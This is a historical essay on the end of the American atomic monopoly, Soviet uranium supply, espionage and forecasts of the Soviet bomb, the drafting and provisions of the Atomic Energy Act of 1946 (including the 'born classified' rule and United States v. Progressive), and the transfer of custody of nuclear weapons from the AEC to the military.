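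Groves, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust* (1945), reported to Patterson on December 3 that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of uranium output from the countries then producing it and about 65 percent of the world's thorium. He put the Trust's share at 35 percent for large, low-grade uranium deposits that a country might develop if it ignored the cost, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He discounted the Russian ore because nobody could use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded." He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of only 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

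Stalin's government pursued uranium regardless of cost. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) traces the effort through published Soviet records. In 1946 the main mining enterprise in Central Asia, which used prison labor, dug 18,000 tons of ore but recovered only seven tons of uranium metal, because the ore averaged about 0.07 percent uranium and Soviet plants extracted only 56 percent of that. By October 1949 the enterprise employed more than 21,000 people. Prospectors found further deposits in Ukraine and the North Caucasus in 1946 and 1947, and by 1949 these finds had secured the supply for the first plutonium reactor.

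Until then, the Soviet Union relied mostly on foreign uranium, which made up 62 of the 100.8 tons it obtained in 1946. The Red Army had occupied the old Czechoslovak mines at Joachimsthal in August 1945. According to the Historical Association, nobody yet knew that neighboring Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had the richest uranium deposits in Europe. Soviet physicists had also found about 100 tons of crude uranium oxide in defeated Germany. The Germans had made it from Congo ore, which the Trust was trying to monopolize.

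The Trust probably slowed the Soviet program. By the end of 1946, Soviet mines had supplied less than half of the uranium for a single experimental reactor. But the Trust's share of the world market gave it little power over a government that could get uranium without buying it there.

### How long the monopoly would last

In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson told Truman on April 25, 1945, that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States could not expect to hold it indefinitely. His colleagues disagreed about how long it would take another nation to catch up. Bush and Conant had estimated three or four years in September 1944, and the Franck committee also thought it would take a few years. Groves told the Interim Committee it would take twenty. In September 1945, Patterson reported in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic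 Bombs* that the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to production thought Russia could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years.

After the war, the Office of Reports and Estimates took over the forecasting, and in 1947 it became part of the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Many of the office's nuclear analysts came from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collects their forecasts, which the table shows alongside the earlier ones.

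| Date | Forecaster | Expected Soviet bomb | Compared with the test of August 29, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 1947–1948 | One to two years too early |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | About 1965 | About sixteen years too late |
| September 1945 | Experts cited by Patterson | 1949–1965 | Correct at the early end |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950–1953 | Four months to four years too late |
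| June 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | January 1950 at the earliest | At least four months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | Nearly four years too late on the probable date |

The CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate as its analysts worked on them. Steury blames the analysts' confidence in estimates of Soviet ore, which rested on prewar geological surveys. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and there was no other use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that it could yield 60 tons of uranium a month, enough to suggest two large plutonium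 reactors. They set the evidence aside because it implied more uranium than they believed the Soviets had, which was 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserve.

Even these figures did not rule out an early bomb. According to Ichikawa, the first Soviet experimental reactor and the first production reactor together needed 150 tons of uranium metal, and 514 tons of oxide contain more than 400 tons of uranium.

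The forecast of June 1947 came closest to the actual date. As a worst case, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942 and would advance at the American pace. That put the first Soviet bomb test in January 1950, but the analysts went on treating 1953 as the likely year. The assumed pace was almost exactly right, and the starting date was about five months too late. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor in Moscow on December 25, 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later, in August 1949.

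The United States detected the Soviet test on September 3, 1949, when a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Truman announced the explosion on September 23. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records, points out that the CIA had repeated its forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 only three days before the announcement. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own work. The network that detected the test had been in routine operation only since that spring. Without it, American leaders might have kept relying on a monopoly they no longer had.

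### What the spies passed on

Soviet intelligence had followed the bomb's development from the start. A copy of the British MAUD report reached Moscow. The historian David Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books, writes that the source was "almost certainly John Cairncross", one of the Soviet agents recruited from Cambridge University.

The most valuable later information came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British scientists, described the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core until it becomes critical. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about the same method, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of parts. In 2019 historians identified a fourth spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer. Outside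 Los Alamos, Pruitt recounts, the engineer Russell McNutt gave away the design of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The British diplomat Donald Maclean reported on the Combined Development Trust.

The Soviet program could not simply copy what it received from intelligence. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, had to hide the source from his colleagues. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account (1995) of Holloway's research, he suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then investigated them themselves. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the work, distrusted the intelligence. Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project by the summer of 1945 but felt no urgency until the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

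Most estimates of the time the spies saved fall between one and two years. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, in Papers Past, reports that AEC chairman Gordon Dean said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by that much. Burr, citing Holloway, puts the time saved by Soviet intelligence on the American program as a whole at a year or two. In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), Harvard historian Mark Kramer says espionage helped Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge."

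Estimates of how much time espionage saved are judgments about how the Soviet program would have gone without spies. Stolen designs could save time only where a lack of knowledge was delaying the work, and for much of this period the Soviets were also short of uranium. Even if the spies saved two full years, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb by about the end of 1951 without them. Espionage shortened the monopoly, but without it the monopoly would still have ended far sooner than the twenty years Groves predicted.

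The espionage historian John Earl Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine for *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* that some of the spies acted because they hoped to prevent a nuclear war by making sure that no one nation had a monopoly on the weapon.

### What secrecy could not protect

The basic physics of fission had been in print since 1939. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that when American journals later stopped publishing articles on the atomic nucleus, a Soviet physicist concluded that the United States had made the subject secret, and Stalin was informed by letter.

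Hiroshima then gave the Soviets their most useful information, that a bomb would work. The Americans had decided in 1942 to pursue several production methods in case some failed, whereas Soviet officials could commit money and labor to a method they knew had succeeded. Steury calls this an "incalculable advantage" and faults the CIA's forecasters for leaving it out when they used the American program to estimate the Soviet timetable. The Soviets could also read the Smyth Report, and they had recruited or captured German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose team set up uranium production at Elektrostal, near Moscow.

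Secrecy still had some value. It kept engineering details from countries without good spies, and it forced the Soviets to check what they stole. Groves knew more than almost anyone about the American plants, but his forecast was the least accurate in the table. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skilled workers and scientists to come close to matching the Manhattan Project, apparently assuming that repeating the work would be as hard as doing it first.

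### Britain's exclusion and its own bomb

The partnership with Britain broke down within months of victory. On November 16, 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help.

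*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department history by Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. American officials did not want plutonium reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. They also feared that a new agreement, which the United Nations Charter would require them to register, might upset the talks on international control. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its atomic projects at home during the war and deserved the information it needed to catch up. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it. Attlee urged King to take his side. According to Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, King declined, and the Canadian embassy merely observed that Canada had given the Americans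 full information about its own work.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 barred the exchange Attlee wanted. Britain still had some leverage through uranium, because the two countries had agreed that July to divide new ore equally. British stocks soon grew far beyond what Britain could use, while the American plants ran short. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada agreed to give the United States most of the ore. They also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas. Arneson conceded that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted, and he blamed the Act.

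By then Britain was building its own bomb. A small group of ministers had secretly decided to build it in January 1947, partly because the Americans had stopped sharing nuclear information, and Britain tested the weapon off the coast of Western Australia on October 3, 1952. Britain took almost six years from that decision, while the Soviet Union took four from Hiroshima. The comparison is loose, since the Soviet government committed far more labor to its project. Still, the American restrictions slowed a wartime ally that had helped create the bomb, and they did not prevent the Soviet Union, the country American officials feared most, from ending the monopoly.

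### What four years of monopoly bought

Some American officials expected the bomb to give them power over the Soviet Union. James Byrnes argued in 1945 that the monopoly would make the Soviets more manageable. At the Potsdam conference that July, Stimson advised Truman to consider how the United States might use the monopoly to change the character of the Soviet state. Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies and replied calmly that he hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

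In his September 11 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) abandoned the idea of using the bomb as a lever to make Russia more free and recommended approaching Moscow directly about controlling the bomb. Patterson agreed and suggested that the United States might stop making bombs and lock away those it had if Britain and Russia accepted matching terms. Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that influential people in a state with such a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The later negotiations at the United Nations failed, and the monopoly neither brought a general settlement on American terms nor deterred the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

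American leaders had several reasons not to threaten or attack the Soviet Union while they alone had the bomb. They had only nine weapons in the middle of 1946 and thirteen a year later. The first American war plan against the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, relied on an early atomic air offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, but it still required a ground invasion. A threat to start such a war might therefore have been hard to believe, and carrying it out would have meant heavy losses. CIA analysts also advised throughout these years that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury credits the analysts with restraining the Western response.

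The mistaken forecasts probably encouraged restraint as well. A government that expected to keep its monopoly until 1953 had little reason to force a confrontation in 1948 or 1949. If its analysts had correctly warned that the monopoly was about to end, advocates of a preventive war could have argued that time was running out, though Truman might not have listened. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 1994 that the West had not been inclined to exploit its advantage through deliberate attack or risky expansion.

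Events after the monopoly ended are the clearest sign that it had some deterrent value. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, and he quotes the historian Evgueni Bajanov's judgment that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength." But the Communist victory in China's civil war in 1949 had also strengthened the bloc, and it mattered more directly to Korea. In Washington, the Soviet test contributed to Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb and to NSC 68, an April 1950 report that called for an enormous increase in military spending. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so the United States kept a large military advantage for several years after it lost the monopoly.

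## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress spent October 1945 to July 1946 deciding who should take over the Manhattan Project. Both main bills would have given a single commission a monopoly over atomic energy. The dispute was over who would sit on the commission, who could overrule it and how much it could keep secret.

### The May–Johnson bill

Before the war ended, two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, began drafting a bill for the Interim Committee, building on earlier work by Bush and Conant. They proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. In July 1945 the Interim Committee agreed to pay commissioners by the day, so that the posts would be less open to political pressure, and to pay the administrator about $15,000 a year. The administrator would probably have taken over daily control.

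Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the bill, which Truman endorsed on October 3, 1945. May's committee held one day of hearings, on October 9. Gosling recounts that Groves, Bush and Conant defended the commission's sweeping powers as necessary to prevent misuse of atomic energy. Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

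Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not support the May-Johnson bill. It allowed military officers to serve as administrator and deputy in some circumstances, and it set heavy penalties for disclosing information. In a petition to May's committee, the scientists warned that security rules would leave the commission "virtually immune from outside criticism or review."

The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how Szilard, Edward Condon, Harold Urey and others took their case to Washington. The scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and won the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation. May agreed to a second day of hearings. The House Military Affairs Committee's majority backed a revised bill in *Atomic power. Atomic energy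 act of 1945* (1945), which also included minority views. Truman then withdrew his support for the bill after his adviser John Snyder told him it neglected research into peaceful uses.

The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, although people remember the dispute as one between soldiers and civilians. The bill's critics objected that it left the army a way to regain influence and gave outsiders few means of checking the commission.

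### McMahon's bill and the spy scare

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. With Condon as adviser, the members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20. It called for full-time commissioners and left basic scientific information free of control, restricting only "related technical information."

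In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), Truman asked for an all-civilian commission, preferably of three members. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material, and thought the disadvantages of this monopoly were small compared with the danger of private ownership. Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He also thought part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners.

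The bill's treatment of secrecy changed after February 1946, when newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed the ring when he defected the previous September. According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked the story. Groves was not especially worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the news badly weakened the campaign against secrecy.

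In April McMahon's committee added a strict secrecy clause and the Vandenberg amendment, named after Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, which created a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commission on defense. The scientists put up little resistance. Wellerstein explains that their movement had lost momentum and that they mainly wanted a law that did not put the military in charge of everything.

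The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1, after little more than two hours of debate and voting, according to Time. The House fought over it for much longer. The Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946) reports that on July 19 members voted 99 to 94 to remove a provision for sharing industrial information with other countries, which Representative Charles Elston of Ohio called an advance promise to give away secrets. The House also added FBI investigations of everyone with access to secret data, a death penalty for the worst disclosures, and a military member of the commission. It passed the amended bill on July 20 by 265 votes to 79.

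In negotiations between the two chambers, senators led by Vandenberg refused to accept the military member, and Time reported that the House backed down. The final Act kept the FBI investigations and the death penalty. It also kept a compromise on sharing information with other countries. Its statement of purpose still included the eventual sharing of industrial information, but section 10 banned this until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Truman signed the Act on August 1.

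### Powers and limits in the Act

The table sets out the main clauses that enlarged the commission's authority beside those that limited it.

| Section | Powers of the commission | Limits on the commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Organization | Five full-time commissioners, eventually serving five-year terms | The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" |
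| 4: Plants | Exclusive ownership of plants for making fissile material, which contractors could operate | The president set the amount to be made each year; small research facilities could stay private |
| 5: Materials | Title to all fissile material; power to add substances to that category and to requisition uranium | The commission had to supply material for independent research and pay for what it took |
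| 6: Weapons | Authority to develop and make bombs | Production needed the president's express consent at least once a year |
| 7: Licenses | Authority to license civilian uses and revoke licenses at any time | New uses had to wait 90 days before Congress; licenses could not be exclusive |
| 8: Treaties | None | A later treaty, or an agreement approved by Congress, would override conflicting parts of the Act |
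| 10: Information | Control of all Restricted Data | Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution |
| 11: Patents | Power to take over inventions and license others to use them | Inventors could claim compensation or royalties and appeal the amount in court |
| 15: Congress | None | The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could summon witnesses and documents |

The president could not remove a commissioner for disagreeing over policy, which gave the commission some independence. But the first five commissioners' terms all expired in August 1948, so the president and the Senate would soon be able to replace them. The president also appointed the general manager, who ran the organization from day to day and had no such protection against removal.

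Before licensing a new use, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects to the president, who passed the report to Congress. After Congress had been in session for 90 days, the commission could issue licenses without congressional approval, unless Congress had passed a law to stop it. The commission also had to refuse or restrict any license that might help a private company build a monopoly.

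The act gave Congress a standing right to information that the army had kept from nearly all members of Congress during the war. The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. It could hire its own experts, and all bills on atomic energy went to it. But Section 19 also allowed Congress to follow the wartime practice of setting aside money with little accounting, by letting the commission account for part of its budget with only its own certificate.

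### Information secret from the moment it exists

Under the usual American system, information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. The U.S. Congress reversed this for atomic energy. It defined Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using fissile material to generate power, except data that the commission decided could be published without harm to "the common defense and security." Any new fact on those subjects was therefore secret until the commission released it, and lawyers later called such information "born classified."

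McMahon's original bill distinguished basic science from technical methods, but the distinction proved hard to apply. One witness told his committee that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion." Wellerstein describes the final clause as the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without giving it the power to create secrets. He considers the result worse than the May–Johnson bill, under which the commission would have marked documents secret much as the army and navy did.

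The definition covered information whether or not it came from the government. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that a private citizen working alone could discover a new fact about bombs and then have no right to keep the notes without a security clearance. Congress gave little thought to this possibility in 1946, when the government controlled nearly all atomic work.

Under the Act, the punishment for disclosing Restricted Data depended on the person's state of mind. Someone who intended to injure the United States could receive death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Without that recommendation, or if the person intended only to help a foreign nation, the maximum was twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Someone who had "reason to believe" that the data would injure the country or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years. The Act also covered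 people who stole, altered or destroyed such material with harmful intent.

For decades the government relied mostly on requests. In March 1950 the commission asked Scientific American to cut passages from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies agreed to stop private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges.

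### United States v. Progressive

The Progressive, a small political magazine, was the first publisher taken to court after refusing to remove material that officials called Restricted Data. In February 1979 it sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8. By then a 1954 law had replaced the 1946 Act, but it defined Restricted Data in nearly the same way.

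The government argued that published facts could become secret again if a writer combined them in a way that revealed something dangerous. The legal columnist Goodale (1979) noted in "Born Classified" that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. Morland and his editors replied that he had used public sources and that the public needed to see how little protection secrecy gave.

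Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked publication of the disputed passages on March 26. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from Morland's article. But he found that it contained important ideas missing from the public literature that could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the magazine, but that wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

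Warren's comparison favors the government whenever it can describe a large enough disaster, however unlikely. His ruling also left unclear whether the 1946 idea was valid. He held that the article probably violated the law on Restricted Data, but he also found that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which would justify an injunction even without that law. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the government could suppress private work that met the definition of Restricted Data but posed little danger.

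Warren heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a closed session that June. Before a higher court could settle the matter, other publications printed essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. It remains the only lawsuit the government has brought to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data. Wellerstein thinks the rule is probably unconstitutional. Since 1998 the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary has had to decide personally, in writing, that privately produced information is Restricted Data. A secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The department has thus restored, for private work, the requirement of a deliberate decision that Congress left out in 1946.

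### A company with a new reactor in 1947

Suppose an electrical manufacturer had used its own money in 1947 to design a reactor that generated electricity from natural uranium. Such a reactor also makes plutonium, which would have determined most of what the Act allowed the company to do.

The company could own only a small research reactor, because the commission had a monopoly on production plants. It could obtain natural uranium under license, but any plutonium the reactor made would belong to the commission, which would pay for it. The company could not avoid these rules by applying for a civilian license and waiting 90 days, because section 7 prohibited licenses for activities that produced fissile material. This excluded the most obvious kind of power plant from the procedure Congress had created for introducing atomic power.

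Under the Act, patent rights depended on how an invention was used. Newman and Miller explained the rules in *Patents and Atomic Energy* soon after the Act passed. Both were lawyers who had worked on the legislation, James Newman as counsel to McMahon's committee. A company could not patent a reactor part that was useful only for making plutonium. If a reactor pump also had uses in ordinary industry, the company could patent it and enforce the patent against other manufacturers, but not against anyone making fissile material or doing nuclear research. If an invention was essential to atomic power, the commission could license competitors to use the patent for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop the licensees from using it.

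The company also had to tell the commission about any invention useful for making plutonium, usually within sixty days, unless it filed a patent application in that time. Newman and Miller argued that the loss of patent rights took away "nothing of practical value," because the inventor could sell only to the government and was assured of a reward. The point about sales is correct but rather circular, since the same Act had eliminated all the other customers. The claim about the reward is overstated. Congress promised "just compensation" to people who lost existing patents, but for new inventions of this kind it provided only that the commission "may grant" an award.

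The design concerned the use of fissile material to generate power, so it became Restricted Data as soon as the engineers worked it out. They needed the commission to release it before they could safely describe it in a journal. Applying for a patent raised the same problem, because an applicant has to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to copy it. If the company wanted a government contract or a license to build production equipment, the FBI also had to investigate every employee who would see Restricted Data.

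That left the company with few ways to make money. It could sell the design or its services to the commission, operate a government-owned reactor under contract, or supply ordinary parts. It could not sell a complete reactor to an electric utility or build a plutonium-producing plant abroad. If a government reactor produced useful power as a by-product, the commission, not the company, could sell it to utilities.

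Congress nearly chose a more generous patent system. House members replaced the Senate's patent clause during debate with one that protected inventors and made no provision for secrecy. Newman and Miller contrasted this with the same members' readiness to impose the death penalty for leaks. The Senate's version survived partly because Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended it for 90 minutes in the negotiations, according to Miller's account, quoted in Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*.

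The army had taken ordinary patent law seriously even for the bomb. Captain Robert Lavender, the wartime program's patent adviser, told McMahon's committee that the government had filed secret patent applications on the weapon itself and kept them in separate safes. He wanted the government to have the earlier filing date if a private inventor tried to patent an atomic bomb.

### What civilian control meant

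Although the Act did not explicitly require the commissioners to be civilians, it barred them from any other employment, which in practice excluded serving officers. Truman noted in his letter that American law had followed the same principle since 1870. Former officers could serve, and one of the first five commissioners, Lewis Strauss, had been a rear admiral.

The armed forces kept two places inside the new organization. The director of the Division of Military Application, which worked on weapons, had to be a member of the armed forces and could remain on active duty. The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose the members of the Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult the committee and keep it fully informed on all matters the committee considered to have military applications, including the storage of bombs and the control of weapons information. The committee could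 not veto what the commission did or failed to do, but it could appeal to either secretary, who could take the matter to the president for a decision.

The president gained the most power under the act. He set the yearly output of fissile material and settled disputes between the commission and the military, and bomb production needed his approval each year. He could also order the commission to hand over weapons, or authorize the armed forces to make their own. Without any change in the law, a president who sided with the military could therefore undo much of the separation that the scientists had fought for. Under Truman the commission held almost all the finished bombs, but from Eisenhower's presidency on, the military held nearly every weapon.

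The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that no part of the Act deals with the use of nuclear weapons, although later writers often cite it as the legal basis for the president's sole authority to launch them. The relevant clause covers the manufacture and custody of weapons, meaning who physically holds them. Congress had spent ten months deciding who could own a reactor or publish a formula, but it left the decision to drop a bomb with the president, who had held that power during the war.

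## Who decided under the Atomic Energy Commission

The 1946 Act divided power over atomic weapons among the president, the five commissioners and Congress. In practice the president and a small group of officials made the main decisions, and most of the people with a legal right to question them did not know how many bombs the country had.

### The number of bombs

The commissioners took over from the army in January 1947 and spent three months reviewing what they had inherited. On April 3 their chairman, David Lilienthal, took them to the White House to report to Truman. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) describe the meeting in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history. Truman read a short report that left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal told him the number. Truman was visibly shocked. He then read that none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian teams who used to assemble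 them had broken up, and that the army had not finished training replacements. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, writes that the country would have needed weeks, at least, to attack the Soviet Union with the thirteen bombs it had material for.

The president's press secretary then interrupted with news that the Senate had just voted 52 to 38 against sending the commissioners' nominations back to committee. Senators had been debating the nominations since March 24, while the weapons program was in serious trouble. Confirmation was one of the Senate's main checks on the commission, and senators used it mostly to argue about whether Lilienthal was too radical and had tolerated Communists when he helped run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company.

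Truman approved the production program for 1947 on April 16. Lilienthal's *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* lists five people at the meeting: Truman, his chief of staff Admiral William Leahy, Secretary of War Patterson, Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal, and Lilienthal. The document they had prepared had blanks, which Lilienthal again filled in aloud. Truman asked him to add the figures in ink and keep the paper at the commission because, according to Hewlett and Duncan, it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

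Congress paid for the bombs without knowing how many there were. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948) reported that after Lilienthal testified in secret to the House Appropriations Committee in February 1948, members told reporters that the country had "an adequate supply" but that they had received no exact figures. Senator McMahon, who became chairman of the Joint Committee in January 1949, told an audience in Detroit that month that he did not know whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the commissioners, high-ranking officers and "a few others" knew. The government first published the current size of its arsenal in May 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

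The secrecy had an obvious purpose in 1947, since a Soviet government that knew how few bombs the United States had would have had less to fear from them. But it also kept the size of the stockpile from people whose job was to judge how many bombs the country needed. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, advised on nuclear policy in 1949 without knowing the number or asking about it. The historians Hewlett and Duncan saw all the commission's records but had to leave weapon numbers out of their book, and The President and the Bomb cautions that commission officials could change what they wrote.

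### Custody and the decision to use the bomb

On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told General Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb "without express authority from the President." Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, links Marshall's note to a cabinet meeting that day, where Truman said he had stopped the atomic bombing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids."

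Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) argues that most people misunderstand Truman's earlier decision. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, the book argues that Truman thought the first target was purely military. Nothing in Stimson's notes on his briefings indicates that he told Truman civilians would die, and a sample announcement prepared for Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Gaps in Stimson's notes don't prove that nobody told Truman, but if Wellerstein is right, Truman took personal control of the bomb after discovering what his officials had not told him.

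Truman gave the AEC all the finished bombs when it took over, and the armed forces began asking for them back. They were supposed to include atomic weapons in their war plans, but they could not practice even with empty bomb casings. The casings were Restricted Data, so anyone who saw them needed a full FBI investigation. The commission replied that the weapons were too complicated and dangerous for soldiers who had not been trained to handle them.

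By May 1948, nobody had settled who could order an atomic attack. That month Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May–Johnson bill, asked the National Security Council, the president's committee on defense and foreign policy, to decide. He suggested that the authority might belong to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to the president, or to "some other agent of the government."

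At a meeting on July 21, 1948, about a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Forrestal, now Secretary of Defense, formally asked Truman to give the military custody of the whole stockpile. According to Wellerstein, who draws on Lilienthal's diary, Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, that crews needed to handle weapons they might have to use, that the military could spread the bombs among bases in advance, and that its experience would improve new designs. Another record, *Meeting at the White House, Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), lists first the argument that whoever had to deliver the bomb should keep it. Lilienthal answered that only the commission had the necessary expertise, but that the larger question was whether civilians or soldiers should control such a weapon.

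Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington compared the bomb to a product that a company improves by listening to its salesmen. He added that a scientist at Los Alamos thought the country should not use it. Truman agreed, unless it was absolutely necessary, and said that "this isn't a military weapon," because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Royall complained that spending 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the AEC would keep the bombs.

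In his public statement of July 24 (Truman Library, 1948), Truman called custody one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities." He also said that Congress had recognized the president's grave responsibility for using the bomb in an emergency. But the Act did not cover use. The National Security Council set that rule in September, when it answered Royall's question in a top-secret paper, NSC-30. NSC-30 left planning to the military but reserved to "the Chief Executive" the decision whether to use atomic weapons, to be made when he considered it necessary. Truman tacitly approved the paper, and Congress did not vote on it. Wellerstein identifies it as the first official document to establish the president's sole authority, which had existed in practice since August 1945.

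NSC-30 did not require a second person to agree to an attack. It was partly meant to end doubt about whether the United States would use the bomb at all, because NSC-30 warned that any such doubt might encourage Soviet aggression. Days after the paper was finished, Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision but would make it if necessary.

### How the military got the bombs

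The AEC lost custody of nuclear weapons through a series of presidential orders over about ten years, and Congress never changed the clause that let the president issue them. The table combines the chronology in Wellerstein's 2012 article with a summary in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which Belk, a White House aide, sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961.

| Date | Decision |
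|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gives the military 90 bomb assemblies without fissile cores, for training |
| Summer 1950 | Truman and the AEC agree to send non-nuclear parts of bombs to Britain and later to Guam and aircraft carriers |
| April 1951 | Truman sends a small number of complete bombs to Guam under military custody |
| September 1952 | Truman agrees that the Defense Department will keep all bombs held overseas and any it needs at home |
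| June 1953 | Eisenhower gives the military enough fissile cores to match the assemblies it already has |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower orders the AEC to keep the most powerful hydrogen bombs, including those overseas |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower approves automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency |
| 1959 | Eisenhower gives the Defense Department full control of all weapons dispersed to bases and ships |
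| 1960 | A presidential directive leaves less than 10 percent of the stockpile with the AEC |

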